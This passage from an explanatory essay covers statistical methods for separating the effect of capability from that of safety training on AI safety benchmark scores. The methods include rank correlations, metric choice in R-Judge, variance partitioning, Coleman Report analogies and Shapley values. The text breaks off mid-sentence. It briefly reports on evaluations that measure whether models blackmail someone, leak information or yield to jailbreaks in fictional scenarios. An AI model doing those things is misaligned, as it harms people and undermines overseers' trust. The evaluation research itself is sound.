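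Their appendix contains some evidence that training changes the relationship. They ran the jailbreak tests on chat models and on 27 base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the post-training that turns them into assistants. The correlation between capability and withstanding human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% for the base models and −31.4% for the chat models. For harmful requests without any jailbreak, it was −65.5% and −18.2%. The likely explanation is that stronger base models are better at producing whatever the prompt calls for, including harmful content, and that post-training weakens this link by teaching models to refuse. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of models don't match exactly and post-training changes much besides refusals.

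Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the effect. If safety scores rose from 80.1 to 80.5 in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but the improvement would be too small for a developer to promote as significant. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises. A test is most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

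Safety scores can have a low correlation with capability even when capability affects them, because it may help a model notice danger and also help it carry out harmful tasks, and the two effects can cancel out. A low correlation also does not make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that produced random scores would have one too.

The study is now mainly a historical starting point. Its main results come from open models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5. It left out nearly all proprietary models for technical reasons, which excluded some of the developers that had invested most in safety training.

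### A 2026 audit of agent tests

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined newer models and tests of how models behave as agents. They first tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They calculated each model's capability score by averaging its standardised results on two knowledge tests, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. This is simpler than using the first principal component, as in *Safetywashing*, but with two positively correlated tests both methods rank the models in the same order.

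They compared capability with three kinds of behaviour. The first was success at ordinary customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. The second was avoiding misaligned acts, measured over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. The third was resisting jailbreaks, measured with 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three jailbreak templates.

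More capable models tended to do better at the ordinary tasks, with a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models. But they tended to do worse at avoiding misaligned acts, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (+0.08).

Wang and colleagues then added newer models, and the negative correlation between capability and avoiding misaligned acts weakened to −0.16 across 40 models. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. These data are too uncertain to show that developers have fixed the problem in newer models. The 95% interval for the change, estimated by repeatedly resampling the models, ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no change. The original and later correlations are also each consistent with zero.

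The correlation for jailbreaks moved in the same direction, from +0.08 to +0.34 across 41 models, and again the interval for the change included zero. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they planned each round after seeing the previous round's results and ran each model only once on each test. It shows that the tendencies in *Safetywashing* can't be assumed to hold for other safety tests or later models, but it doesn't establish new values.

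### How the metric changes the answer

The audit also shows how a scoring rule can create or remove a link with capability. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues reran, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score is F1, which combines two rates: precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

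F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, because it catches every unsafe record, and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe, rewards different behaviour. The always-"unsafe" program gets zero, but a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. The choice between these measures largely decides whether R-Judge seems to follow capability:

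| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

These figures come from the same 20 models reading the same records, so R-Judge can be made to look independent of capability by reporting specificity, or like a capability test by reporting F1. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is the fairest of the four metrics because a model that gives every record the same label can't score above 0.5. Its correlation with MMLU is high, which suggests that telling safe from unsafe records is largely a matter of ability. The low correlation for specificity alone doesn't contradict this, since a model can achieve high specificity by rarely labeling records unsafe.

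### Too few models

Correlations from a handful of models are very unstable. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety scores on R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. This suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour also completed more of the harmful tasks. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off had come from the particular models they started with.

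The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also fell as more models were added, from 0.85 across the first nine to 0.16 across 20. With only the first nine, specificity would have looked almost like a measure of capability.

This is what we would expect from chance. If two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation in a random sample of n models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For seven models this is 0.41, so a correlation of −0.64 is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues checked this by drawing random groups of seven from their 18 models. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation between the two safety scores was at least 0.5 in either direction.

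For the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, the standard deviation would be 0.20. On this basis, correlations around 80% are far too large to be due to chance, but those around 30%, positive or negative, could easily be. The real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives, because the models aren't independent. Eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and probably share much of their training data and methods. Removing a single developer's models from Wang and colleagues' group of 18 moved the near-zero correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

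### Within and between developers

A correlation across all models mixes two comparisons. One is between a developer's weaker and stronger models, and the other is between developers. The first is closer to the question of what happens from one release to the next. Wang and colleagues calculated it for the six developers with at least four models in the larger group:

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding misaligned acts | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
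|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are fairly close to zero, but the individual correlations aren't, so "no relationship" describes them poorly. Stronger models tended to be safer on both measures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and less safe on both at Google, Meta and Mistral. With so few models per developer, some of these differences are bound to be due to chance. Even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would have a one in 24 chance of occurring if its four models were ordered randomly, and the table contains 12 correlations.

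The positive figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show that capability made their models safer, because a developer's stronger models are often its newer ones, with newer safety training. Comparing models from one developer controls for whatever stays constant across them, such as a lasting policy on what to refuse, but not for anything that changed along with capability.

Differences between developers are easier to see. Three models with almost the same capability score, about 0.8 on the audit's scale, avoided misaligned acts at very different rates: OpenAI's o3-mini in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure doesn't explain these differences. Among all models with a capability score above 0.4, the share of decisions that avoided misaligned acts ranged from 1% to 100%.

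Wang and colleagues took the seven developers with at least three models, adjusted the safety ranks for capability and calculated how strongly the remaining differences were concentrated between developers rather than among each developer's own models. On a scale where 1 means that all the remaining differences lie between developers, misaligned acts scored 0.34 and jailbreaks 0.57. This is consistent with safety recipes mattering a great deal, but developers also differ in their data, model designs and the jobs they train models for. Wang and colleagues therefore decline to treat these figures as the share of the differences that developers caused.

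Models that completed less of the harmful work in AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for capability. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Still, the correlation suggests that willingness to comply is a fairly consistent trait that a model's score on knowledge tests doesn't reveal. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of +0.17 to +0.97 when the researchers resampled developers instead of individual models.

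### What one capability number leaves out

All of these comparisons measure capability with a single score, which may not be enough. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families, which are sets of models built in the same way at different sizes. As in *Safetywashing*, the first principal component captured most of the variation in test results, here nearly 80%. The first three together captured about 97%. The second component mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

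A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance will grow with the resources used to train it. Within each family, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If S is a model's capability, C the computation used to train it and f its family, the relationship is:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families because some developers get more capability than others from the same computation. This is a reason not to use computation as a substitute for capability when comparing developers, because any safety benefit of the extra capability a developer gets from more efficient training could look like the result of better safety training.

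Ruan and colleagues also showed that simple tests can predict more complicated abilities. They fitted a formula using only weaker models, and it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Programming ability had a large weight in the formula, which suggests that a capability score used with agent-safety tests should include programming. MMLU and GPQA don't test programming directly.

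Deciding which tests belong in the capability score is also difficult. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA among their capability tests, while Ren and colleagues treat it as a safety test. Either choice is defensible, but a researcher who used the same test in both scores would partly be correlating the safety score with itself.

Kearns (2025) raises two more basic objections in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One objection is that the first principal component may mostly reflect model size, and so reveal little about any particular ability. The other is that principal component analysis makes no allowance for error. It treats every difference in results as meaningful, including those caused by mislabelled answers or by models having seen test questions during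 training.

Psychologists deal with the second problem with factor models, which treat each test result as a combination of underlying abilities and an error specific to that test. Kearns combines factor models with scaling laws, so that model size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence test results, with some error. According to Kearns, this approach predicts results on unfamiliar tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

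For attributing safety gains, the objection about size is less serious than the one about error. If a developer makes a model safer by making it larger, that is a gain from capability, and the capability score should reflect it. Size also seems to account for only part of general capability. Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis of 591 models in which size explained just 25% of the variation in the general factor. Error matters more because any error in the capability score carries over into every later calculation that uses it.

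### What error does to later adjustments

Researchers who want to compare models "at equal capability" usually fit a line that predicts safety scores from capability scores, then examine the differences between the actual and predicted safety scores. Suppose that models with a new safety method are on average 10 points more capable than models without it, that each point of true capability adds one point to the safety score, and that the method has no effect. The models with the method will score 10 points higher on safety on average, and a perfect adjustment for capability would remove all 10 points.

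Now suppose that 30% of the variation in measured capability within each group is random error. Some models will look stronger or weaker than they are, which flattens the fitted line, so each measured point of capability predicts only 0.7 points of safety. The adjustment then removes 7 points instead of 10, and the other 3 are wrongly attributed to a safety method that had no effect.

In general, if λ is the share of measured variation within the groups that is real, β is the effect of one point of capability and Δ is the capability gap between the groups, the amount wrongly credited to the method is:

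(1 − λ) × β × Δ

If capability lowers the safety score, β is negative and the error makes the method look worse than it is. Either way, the adjusted estimate falls between the raw difference and the correct one. Collecting more models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. A better capability score reduces it, and a good estimate of λ can be used to correct for it.

Random error seems to be small in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Based on the uncertainty they report for each model, the selection of questions would account for only about 6% of the variation between models on MMLU and 4% on GPQA, even for the least certain models. A larger problem is that these two tests measure knowledge, while most of the safety tests involve acting. Their capability score has a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, so models with similar knowledge could still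 differ considerably as agents. Adjusting for knowledge doesn't remove those differences, which may then look like differences in safety training.

Errors that favour particular developers are harder to correct. If a developer's training data include the test questions, its models will seem more capable than they are. On a safety test where capability helps, they will look less safe than their measured capability predicts, even if their safety training is equally good. Differences in how developers run the tests can have similar effects. Wang and colleagues first used the capability results that developers published, then reran MMLU and GPQA under the same conditions for every model. In an analysis that combined these two tests with three safety tests, MMLU's loading on the first component, a measure of how closely it followed the main pattern in the results, rose from 0.42 to 0.74 after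 the rerun.

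## Dividing explained variance between capability and safety training

The comparisons so far adjusted safety scores for capability alone. A researcher who also has a measure of each model's safety training can put both into one regression and calculate how much of the variation in safety scores each accounts for. This method, called variance partitioning or commonality analysis, is a reasonable way to describe what predicts safety scores across models. However, people often read the results as the amount each factor contributed to a gain, and that reading can be badly wrong.

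### Unique and shared parts

A regression on capability finds the straight line that predicts the safety scores with the smallest total squared error. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

It is 0 if the predictions are no better than giving every model the average score, and 1 if they are all exact. Let C be capability and T the amount of safety training. A researcher fits three regressions, one on C, one on T and one on both, and combines their R² values:

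unique to C = R²(C,T) − R²(T)

unique to T = R²(C,T) − R²(C)

shared = R²(C) + R²(T) − R²(C,T)

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Factors of Kinematics in Traumatic Brain Injury from Head Impacts*, used these formulas to find which features of a blow to the head best predict how much the brain deforms. A predictor's unique part is how much the fit improves when it is added to a regression that already contains the other predictor. The shared part is the variation that either predictor could explain alone.

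Suppose that capability and safety training each have a correlation of 0.8 with the safety score and 0.9 with each other. Each predicts 0.8², or 0.64, of the variation by itself. If r_C and r_T are their correlations with the safety score and r is their correlation with each other, the R² for both together is:

R²(C,T) = (r_C² + r_T² − 2 × r_C × r_T × r) / (1 − r²) = 0.128 / 0.19 = 0.674

Each unique part is therefore 0.034 and the shared part is 0.606, which is 90% of the variance the two predictors explain. The regression still uses the shared part to predict scores. Waldorp and Marsman (2020) make this point in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, replying to critics who thought such methods discard shared variance. R² includes all of the shared variance, although the predictors' separate contributions do not.

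The shared part is usually drawn as the overlap of two circles, but it can also be negative when the two factors pull in opposite directions. Suppose that, with training held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in capability lowers the safety score by 0.4 standard deviations, because stronger models can do more harm. The same rise in training, with capability held fixed, raises the score by 0.8. If capability and training have a correlation of 0.5, stronger models tend to have just enough extra training to cancel the harm, and capability alone doesn't predict the safety score. R² is 0 for capability, 0.36 for training and 0.48 for both. The unique parts are then 0.12 and 0.48, and the shared part is −0.12. A researcher who looked only at capability would conclude that it had no bearing on safety. A pattern like this could lie behind the near-zero correlation between capability and jailbreak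 resistance in the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, although their data don't show that it does.

### Order of entry and collinearity

Researchers often add predictors to a regression one at a time and credit each with the increase in R² when it enters. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, entering capability first gives it 0.64 and leaves 0.034 for safety training. Entering training first reverses the two figures. The first predictor gets 19 times as much credit as the second, although both are equally correlated with the safety score, because it is credited with all the explained variance they share.

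OpenAI's alignment work on Astra started with the pretraining data. For a model like this, a researcher can't justify putting capability first by arguing that pretraining makes a model capable before post-training makes it safe. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would give each factor 0.337, but this is a rule for sharing the credit and adds no information about how much each factor deserves.

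A high correlation between predictors, or collinearity, also makes the estimates imprecise. The regression estimates the effect of training by comparing models that have similar capability but different training. When the two nearly always rise together, there are few such models. With both predictors and the safety score in standard deviations, the standard error of each coefficient for n models is:

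√[(1 − R²) / ((n − 3) × (1 − r²))]

In the example, both coefficients are 0.42. With 26 models, the number of chat models in *Safetywashing*, the standard error is 0.27 and the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.99. Safety training could have no effect or a very large one, even though the two predictors together clearly matter. The interval is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated and the unexplained variation were the same. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 660 models.

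The unique parts are just as unstable. If capability's correlation with the safety score were 0.82 instead of 0.80, and training's were 0.78, capability's unique part would be 0.073, nearly eight times training's 0.009. Changes of 0.02 are well within the error of any correlation from 26 models.

### The Coleman Report

Education researchers argued at length about these problems in the 1960s. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 called for a survey of unequal opportunity in education, and Coleman, Campbell and colleagues (1966) published the results as *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, soon known as the Coleman Report. Most people expected it to confirm that poor and minority children did badly because their schools lacked resources (Gamoran and Long, 2006, *Equality of Educational Opportunity: A 40-Year Retrospective*). The report instead found that school resources explained little of the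 variation in test scores and that family background explained much more. One sociologist summarized this as showing that schools make no difference and families do.

That went further than the report did. Coleman and colleagues also found that school quality mattered more for the average minority pupil than for the average white pupil, and that minority pupils' results were strongly related to their schoolmates' backgrounds. But in their main analysis, they accounted for family background first and then measured how much school characteristics added. Children from richer families tended to go to better schools, so this order attributed the explained variance that background and school characteristics shared to background.

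Bowles and Levin (1968), in *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, objected that the statistical methods were unsuitable for predictors that depended on one another. They also thought the survey had measured school resources poorly and controlled inadequately for social background, and they concluded that the data did not support many of its findings.

Cain and Watts (1968), in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, considered the argument about order pointless, because neither side had a proper theory of how schools affect achievement. Their main complaint was that explained variance is the wrong measure for choosing a policy, whatever the order. They showed this with an invented model of pupils' results:

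result = 1 + school quality + 2 × background + error

School quality, background and the error each have a variance of 1, and the error is unrelated to the other two. Cain and Watts then imagined schools on wheels that the authorities could move to rich or poor communities. Wherever a school is, each unit of quality adds one point to a pupil's result. If the authorities assign schools at random, school quality uniquely explains 17% of the variance in results. If they send the best schools to the richest communities until quality and background have a correlation of 0.9, school quality uniquely explains only 2%.

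This follows from Cain and Watts's formula for the unique part, β² × (1 − R²_other), where β is the predictor's standardised coefficient and R²_other is the share of its variance that the other predictors explain. As R²_other approaches 1, the unique part approaches zero, even if β is large. They warn that such measures risk "declaring a policy feeble simply because historically it was not vigorously applied".

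They recommended comparing how much results would improve if the authorities spent the same amount on each thing they could change. In their example, height explains more of the variation in body weight than sugar consumption does, but that doesn't help someone who wants to lose weight. A developer deciding whether to cut its safety programme similarly needs to know how many points the programme adds and at what cost. Capability could explain most of the variation between models without affecting either figure.

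The critics showed only that the analysis could not rule out a large effect of school resources. Hoxby takes a similar view many years later in Education Next's *The Immensity of The Coleman Data Project*. She accepts the calculations as an analysis of variance but rejects the causal conclusion Coleman drew from them.

### Explained variance and the size of a gain

A factor that is the same for everyone explains none of the variation between them. *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects* (Stratton and Thor, 2026) gives the example of education. If all workers had the same schooling, it would explain no variation in wages, even if it raised them a great deal. The same applies to safety training. Suppose a method adds 10 points to any model's safety score, and developers choose which models get it without regard to capability. If a share p of the models use it, the method contributes 10² ×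 p × (1 − p) to the variance of the scores. This comes to 25 when half the models use it, 9 when nine in ten do, and zero when they all do. Once more than half the models use the method, wider adoption makes it look less important, even though every model that uses it still gains 10 points.

The invented developer's four models show how much the mix of models matters. Their scores are 60 with the old capability and old recipe, 80 with only the new capability, 90 with only the new recipe, and 95 with both. A researcher could analyse several different collections of such models, with the same four scores throughout:

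| Models in the analysis | Unique to capability | Unique to safety recipe | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Nine like the old release, nine like the new one, one of each missing model | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Only the two published releases | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the two models with the new recipe | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the remaining 0.08 is the interaction, which the sum of two separate effects can't capture. The second row is probably the most realistic, since developers usually improve capability and safety training together. In that row, the recipe's unique part falls from 0.70 to 0.16, although the new recipe still adds 30 points to the weaker model and 15 to the stronger one. With only the two published releases, the two predictors are interchangeable, so all the variation is shared. When both models have the new recipe,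 capability explains all the variation, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the recipe had no effect.

An important effect can also explain very little variance when the outcome is rare. Aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack in one well-known trial but explained only 0.11% of the variance, according to the statistics teaching note *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*. The same may apply to serious harm from AI agents. If a safety method reduces harmful runs from 2% to 1%, and half the runs in a study use it, it explains about 0.17% of the variance in whether a run causes harm. Over a million runs, it would prevent about 10,000 harmful ones. Abelson (1985) argues in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* that a baseball player's skill similarly explains surprisingly little of what happens in a single at-bat but matters a lot over many.

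Stratton and Thor propose a causal version of R² for people who want to explain variation. They estimate a factor's average effect from an experiment, use that effect to predict outcomes in ordinary data, and calculate the share of the variance the predictions account for. In data from Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes, class size predicted 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally explained only 3%. For AI models, the experiment would be training the same model with and without a safety method, and the ordinary data would be the scores of published models.

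Even causal R² doesn't divide the variation into shares that add up to the total. In the example where 90% of the explained variation is shared, suppose experiments confirmed that both coefficients of 0.42 were true effects. The causal R² would be 0.50 for capability and 0.50 for safety training, but 0.67 for the two together. The separate figures add up to more than 0.67 because removing either effect also removes the extra variation that arises when strong models have more safety training. Stratton and Thor describe their measure as mainly a way to explain differences, and say that a policymaker who wants to raise incomes may care only about the effect of education.

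### Crediting the remainder to safety training

Data on safety training are hard to find. A researcher can estimate its contribution without them, but the estimate is biased whenever more capable models tend to have had more safety training. The method is to fit a line that predicts safety scores from capability alone, subtract the predicted gain between two releases from the actual gain, and credit the remainder to safety training. *Safetywashing* recommends a similar comparison as a test that safety claims should pass.

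To see why, suppose that the safety score S depends on capability, training and everything else (e):

S = aC + bT + e

Here a is the effect of one point of capability and b the effect of one unit of training. Suppose that T rises by d units, on average, for each extra point of C across the models, and that e is unrelated to C. In a regression on capability alone, the slope also includes the effect of the training that comes with capability, so it equals a + bd. Chen (2014), in *Covariance among independent variables determines the overfitting and underfitting problems*, derives the same result for ecological data, with d equal to the covariance of the two predictors divided by the variance of the one in the regression.

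Let Δ stand for the change from the old release to the new one. The remainder is the actual gain minus the predicted gain:

remainder = (aΔC + bΔT + Δe) − (a + bd)ΔC = b(ΔT − dΔC) + Δe

Training actually contributes bΔT. Apart from whatever Δe adds or removes, the remainder is too small by bdΔC because it includes only the effect of training beyond what is normal for a model of that capability.

For example, let a and b both be 1 and d be 0.8. A new release is 10 points more capable and has 8 more units of safety training, so its score rises by 18 points, of which 8 come from training. The fitted line has a slope of 1.8 and predicts the full 18-point gain, leaving no remainder. A developer that trains its models as much as its competitors do would therefore get no credit for that training. If the release had 12 more units of training instead of 8, the remainder would be 4 points, even though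 training contributed 12.

The shortcut can also give training too much credit, because the remainder includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as a revised test or better test recognition. If capability and training each have a correlation of 0.8 with the safety score and 0.9 with each other, capability leaves 36% of the variation in the score unexplained, and adding training explains only 3.4 percentage points of that. Random error in the capability score further biases the result, in training's favour if capability raises safety. These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. Fitting the line only to models with the same safety recipe is one way to avoid the bias from correlated training, because training then doesn't rise with capability.

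Economists use a similar shortcut in growth accounting. They estimate how much of a country's economic growth came from additional capital and labour, and usually treat the remainder, called the Solow residual, as a measure of technological progress. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and a third of national income goes to capital, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7. Economists attribute the remaining 1.3 points to technology, although that figure also includes any measurement errors and the effects of omitted causes.

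In growth accounting, economists normally take the weights from the shares of income that capital and labour receive, so a correlation between investment and technology doesn't inflate them. A correlation between safety training and capability does inflate the slope in a regression of safety on capability, and there is no comparable outside source for how much a one-point gain in capability raises the safety score. Even with correct weights, when new technology encourages investment, growth accounting credits the resulting growth to capital. Similarly, if safety training makes a model better at following instructions and this raises its capability score, some of the benefit of safety training will count as a gain from capability.

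### Measuring safety training

Including safety training in the regression avoids the shortcut but requires a number for T, and every candidate measure has serious weaknesses. A yes/no indicator, such as whether a developer used adversarial training, is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a brief trial from a major programme, and it becomes useless once every developer uses the technique. Counting the safety examples in the training data measures the amount of training better, but a thousand well-chosen examples may improve safety more than a million repetitive ones.

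Computing power is hard to use for comparing safety training across developers because they often can't separate what they spend on it from the rest. The same reinforcement learning can teach a model both to reason and to follow rules. Staff effort is also a flawed measure because it includes research that never reaches a model. Large developers are likely to have more people working on both safety and capability, which makes the collinearity worse. Developers also rarely publish these figures in enough detail for outsiders to use. Inferring the amount of safety training from how often a model refuses harmful requests would be circular, because many safety tests partly measure refusals.

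An imprecise measure of T makes capability look more important. Suppose that random error makes up 30% of the variation in measured training, in the same example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, while capability has no error:

| | Unique to capability | Unique to training | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training measured exactly | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.606 |
| 30% of measured variation is error | 0.202 | 0.010 | 0.438 |

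Capability's unique part is now about 20 times as large as training's, although their true effects are equal. Some of training's effect shows up as an effect of capability because the exact capability score carries information about a model's true training that the training measure misses. This is a serious concern for AI models because public tests measure capability fairly precisely, while most information about training is vague. Bowles and Levin made a similar criticism of the Coleman Report's measures of school resources.

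The number of models also limits this analysis. A regression with two predictors normally fits any three models perfectly, so its R² is 1 whether or not the predictors have anything to do with safety. With seven models and two unrelated predictors, R² averages 0.33 by chance, and adding a predictor for every safety method quickly raises that figure. Zhan and colleagues had up to 84 features of each head impact, and left their two smallest datasets, with 53 and 48 impacts, out of the commonality analysis because it needs more cases than features. A list of comparable AI releases could easily be shorter than either of those datasets.

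Several models from one developer also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose a study has 24 models, four from each of six developers, and each developer uses one recipe for all its models. The study can then compare only six recipes. If the unexplained parts of the scores have a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer, the 24 models provide about as much information about the recipes as 10 independent models would (24 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6). An interval that treats them as 24 independent models will be much too narrow.

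A researcher can remove lasting differences between developers by giving each one its own intercept in the regression. A developer whose safety training recipe never changed then provides no direct evidence about the effect of safety training. If a developer changed its recipe with each release, the recipe's effect may be even harder to separate from that of capability than it was in the comparison across all developers.

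## Dividing the gain between two releases with Shapley values

Suppose the invented developer trains both missing models and now has all four scores: 60 for the old release, 80 with only the greater capability, 90 with only the new recipe and 95 with both. How much of the 35-point gain it credits to capability still depends on which change it counts first:

| Order of changes | Points from capability | Points from the recipe |
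|---|---|---|
| Capability first | 20 | 15 |
| Recipe first | 5 | 30 |

Both rows add up to 35, but capability gets 57% of the gain in one and 14% in the other. The order matters because the changes overlap. A stronger model would presumably have avoided some of the failures that the new recipe prevents. If the developer makes each change separately to the old release, the gains are 20 and 30 points. Their total of 50 is 15 more than the changes achieve together, so the interaction is −15.

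### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Demographers and economists faced this problem long ago when comparing groups of people. If one group earns more than another, its members may have more schooling, or employers may pay them more for the same schooling. The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits the gap into these two parts. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the original version as assuming that the outcome in each group is a linear function of the group's characteristics.

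AI releases fit the same form if capability is the characteristic and the safety recipe determines the line. Let X be 0 for the old capability and 1 for the new. The two lines are then:

old recipe: score = 60 + 20X

new recipe: score = 90 + 5X

Capability explains a part of the gain equal to the change in X times the slope, which is 20 points with the old recipe's slope and 5 with the new one's. The recipe accounts for the other 15 or 30 points. Economists call choosing the slope the choice of a reference group, and it amounts to choosing an order. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse a study's conclusions, as it does here: capability accounts for most of the gain with the old slope but only a seventh of it with the new one.

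Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting the interaction separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), for example, divides a change in jobs' exposure to AI into reallocation, redesign and interaction. For the invented developer, this method would attribute 20 points to capability, 30 to the recipe and −15 to the interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends this approach with the example of instant coffee. A cup requires both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went in last is arbitrary.

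The three-part version depends on the starting point, though not on the order of the changes. If the developer starts from the new release and takes changes away, it loses 5 points by removing the extra capability and 15 by removing the new recipe. The other 15 points disappear only if it removes both. The same four models therefore give 5, 15 and 15 instead of 20, 30 and −15. Either set of figures describes the gain well as long as the starting point is clear, but neither gives two shares that add up to 35.

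### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a cooperative game, v(S) is what a group of players S can earn together, and a group with no members earns nothing. Here the players are capability and the recipe, and the earnings are points gained over the old release. Capability alone adds 20 points, the recipe alone adds 30, and both together add 35.

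A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For player i in a game with n players:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum covers all n! orders, and P is the set of players that come before i in each order. Two players have only two orders, so the shares are:

capability: (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points

recipe: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points

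Capability gets 36% of the gain and the recipe gets 64%. Each share also equals the effect of changing that cause alone in the old release, plus half of the interaction. Economists use the same averaging. For example, *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) applies it to changes in the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, where the results would otherwise depend on the order of the calculation.

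Averaging isn't the only way to get shares that add up. The developer could put a weight w on the order with capability first, which gives capability 20w + 5(1 − w) points, or anything from 5 to 20. The case for equal weights rests on four axioms, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
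- Null player: a cause that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two causes that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two games, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies all four properties. Linearity is useful when a safety score is the average of several tests, because the developer can then divide the gain on each test separately and average the shares.

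The rule needs a score for every combination of causes, and n causes have 2ⁿ combinations. Capability and one recipe require four models, but capability and ten separate safety methods require 2,048. Rozemberczki and colleagues explain that researchers usually save work by randomly sampling the orders in which causes are added. This helps less when each step in a sampled order may require the developer to train another model.

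### Points and proportions

The division also depends on the scale. The four scores of 60, 80, 90 and 95 correspond to failure rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Greater capability halves the failure rate under either recipe, and the new recipe cuts it to a quarter at either capability level. On a logarithmic scale, halving the failure rate is always a change of the same size, so the effects add exactly and the order no longer matters. Together they reduce failures by a factor of eight, so capability's share is log 2 / log 8, or one third, and the recipe's is log 4 / log 8, or two thirds.

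The interaction of −15 points therefore arises from measuring in points. The recipe prevents fewer failures in the stronger model because that model has fewer to prevent, but it removes the same proportion in both models. Because the interaction depends on the scale, a claim that capability and safety training interact is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which scale was used.

In this example, capability's Shapley share is similar on both scales, at 36% in points and 33% in logarithms. The two shares can differ much more. If the new recipe cut failures to a hundredth instead of a quarter, the failure rates would be 40%, 20%, 0.4% and 0.2%, and capability would get 25% of the gain in points and 13% in logarithms.

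Points are the better scale if each failure does about the same harm and the aim is to measure how much harm the developer prevented. Logarithms describe the changes better in this example, because a single number gives each change's effect at any starting level. They don't work if a model has no failures, and they can make a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% look as important as one from 40% to 20%.

### How the causes are listed

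Shapley shares can change even when the models and the scale stay the same. Suppose the new recipe consists of two methods that work only together, such as a written set of rules and training that teaches the model to consult them. Either method alone adds nothing, and both together have the recipe's usual effect. If the developer lists them as separate causes, there are three players and six orders. Capability comes last in two of the six orders and adds 5 points there. In the other four, at least one method is still missing when capability joins, so capability adds 20. Its share is:

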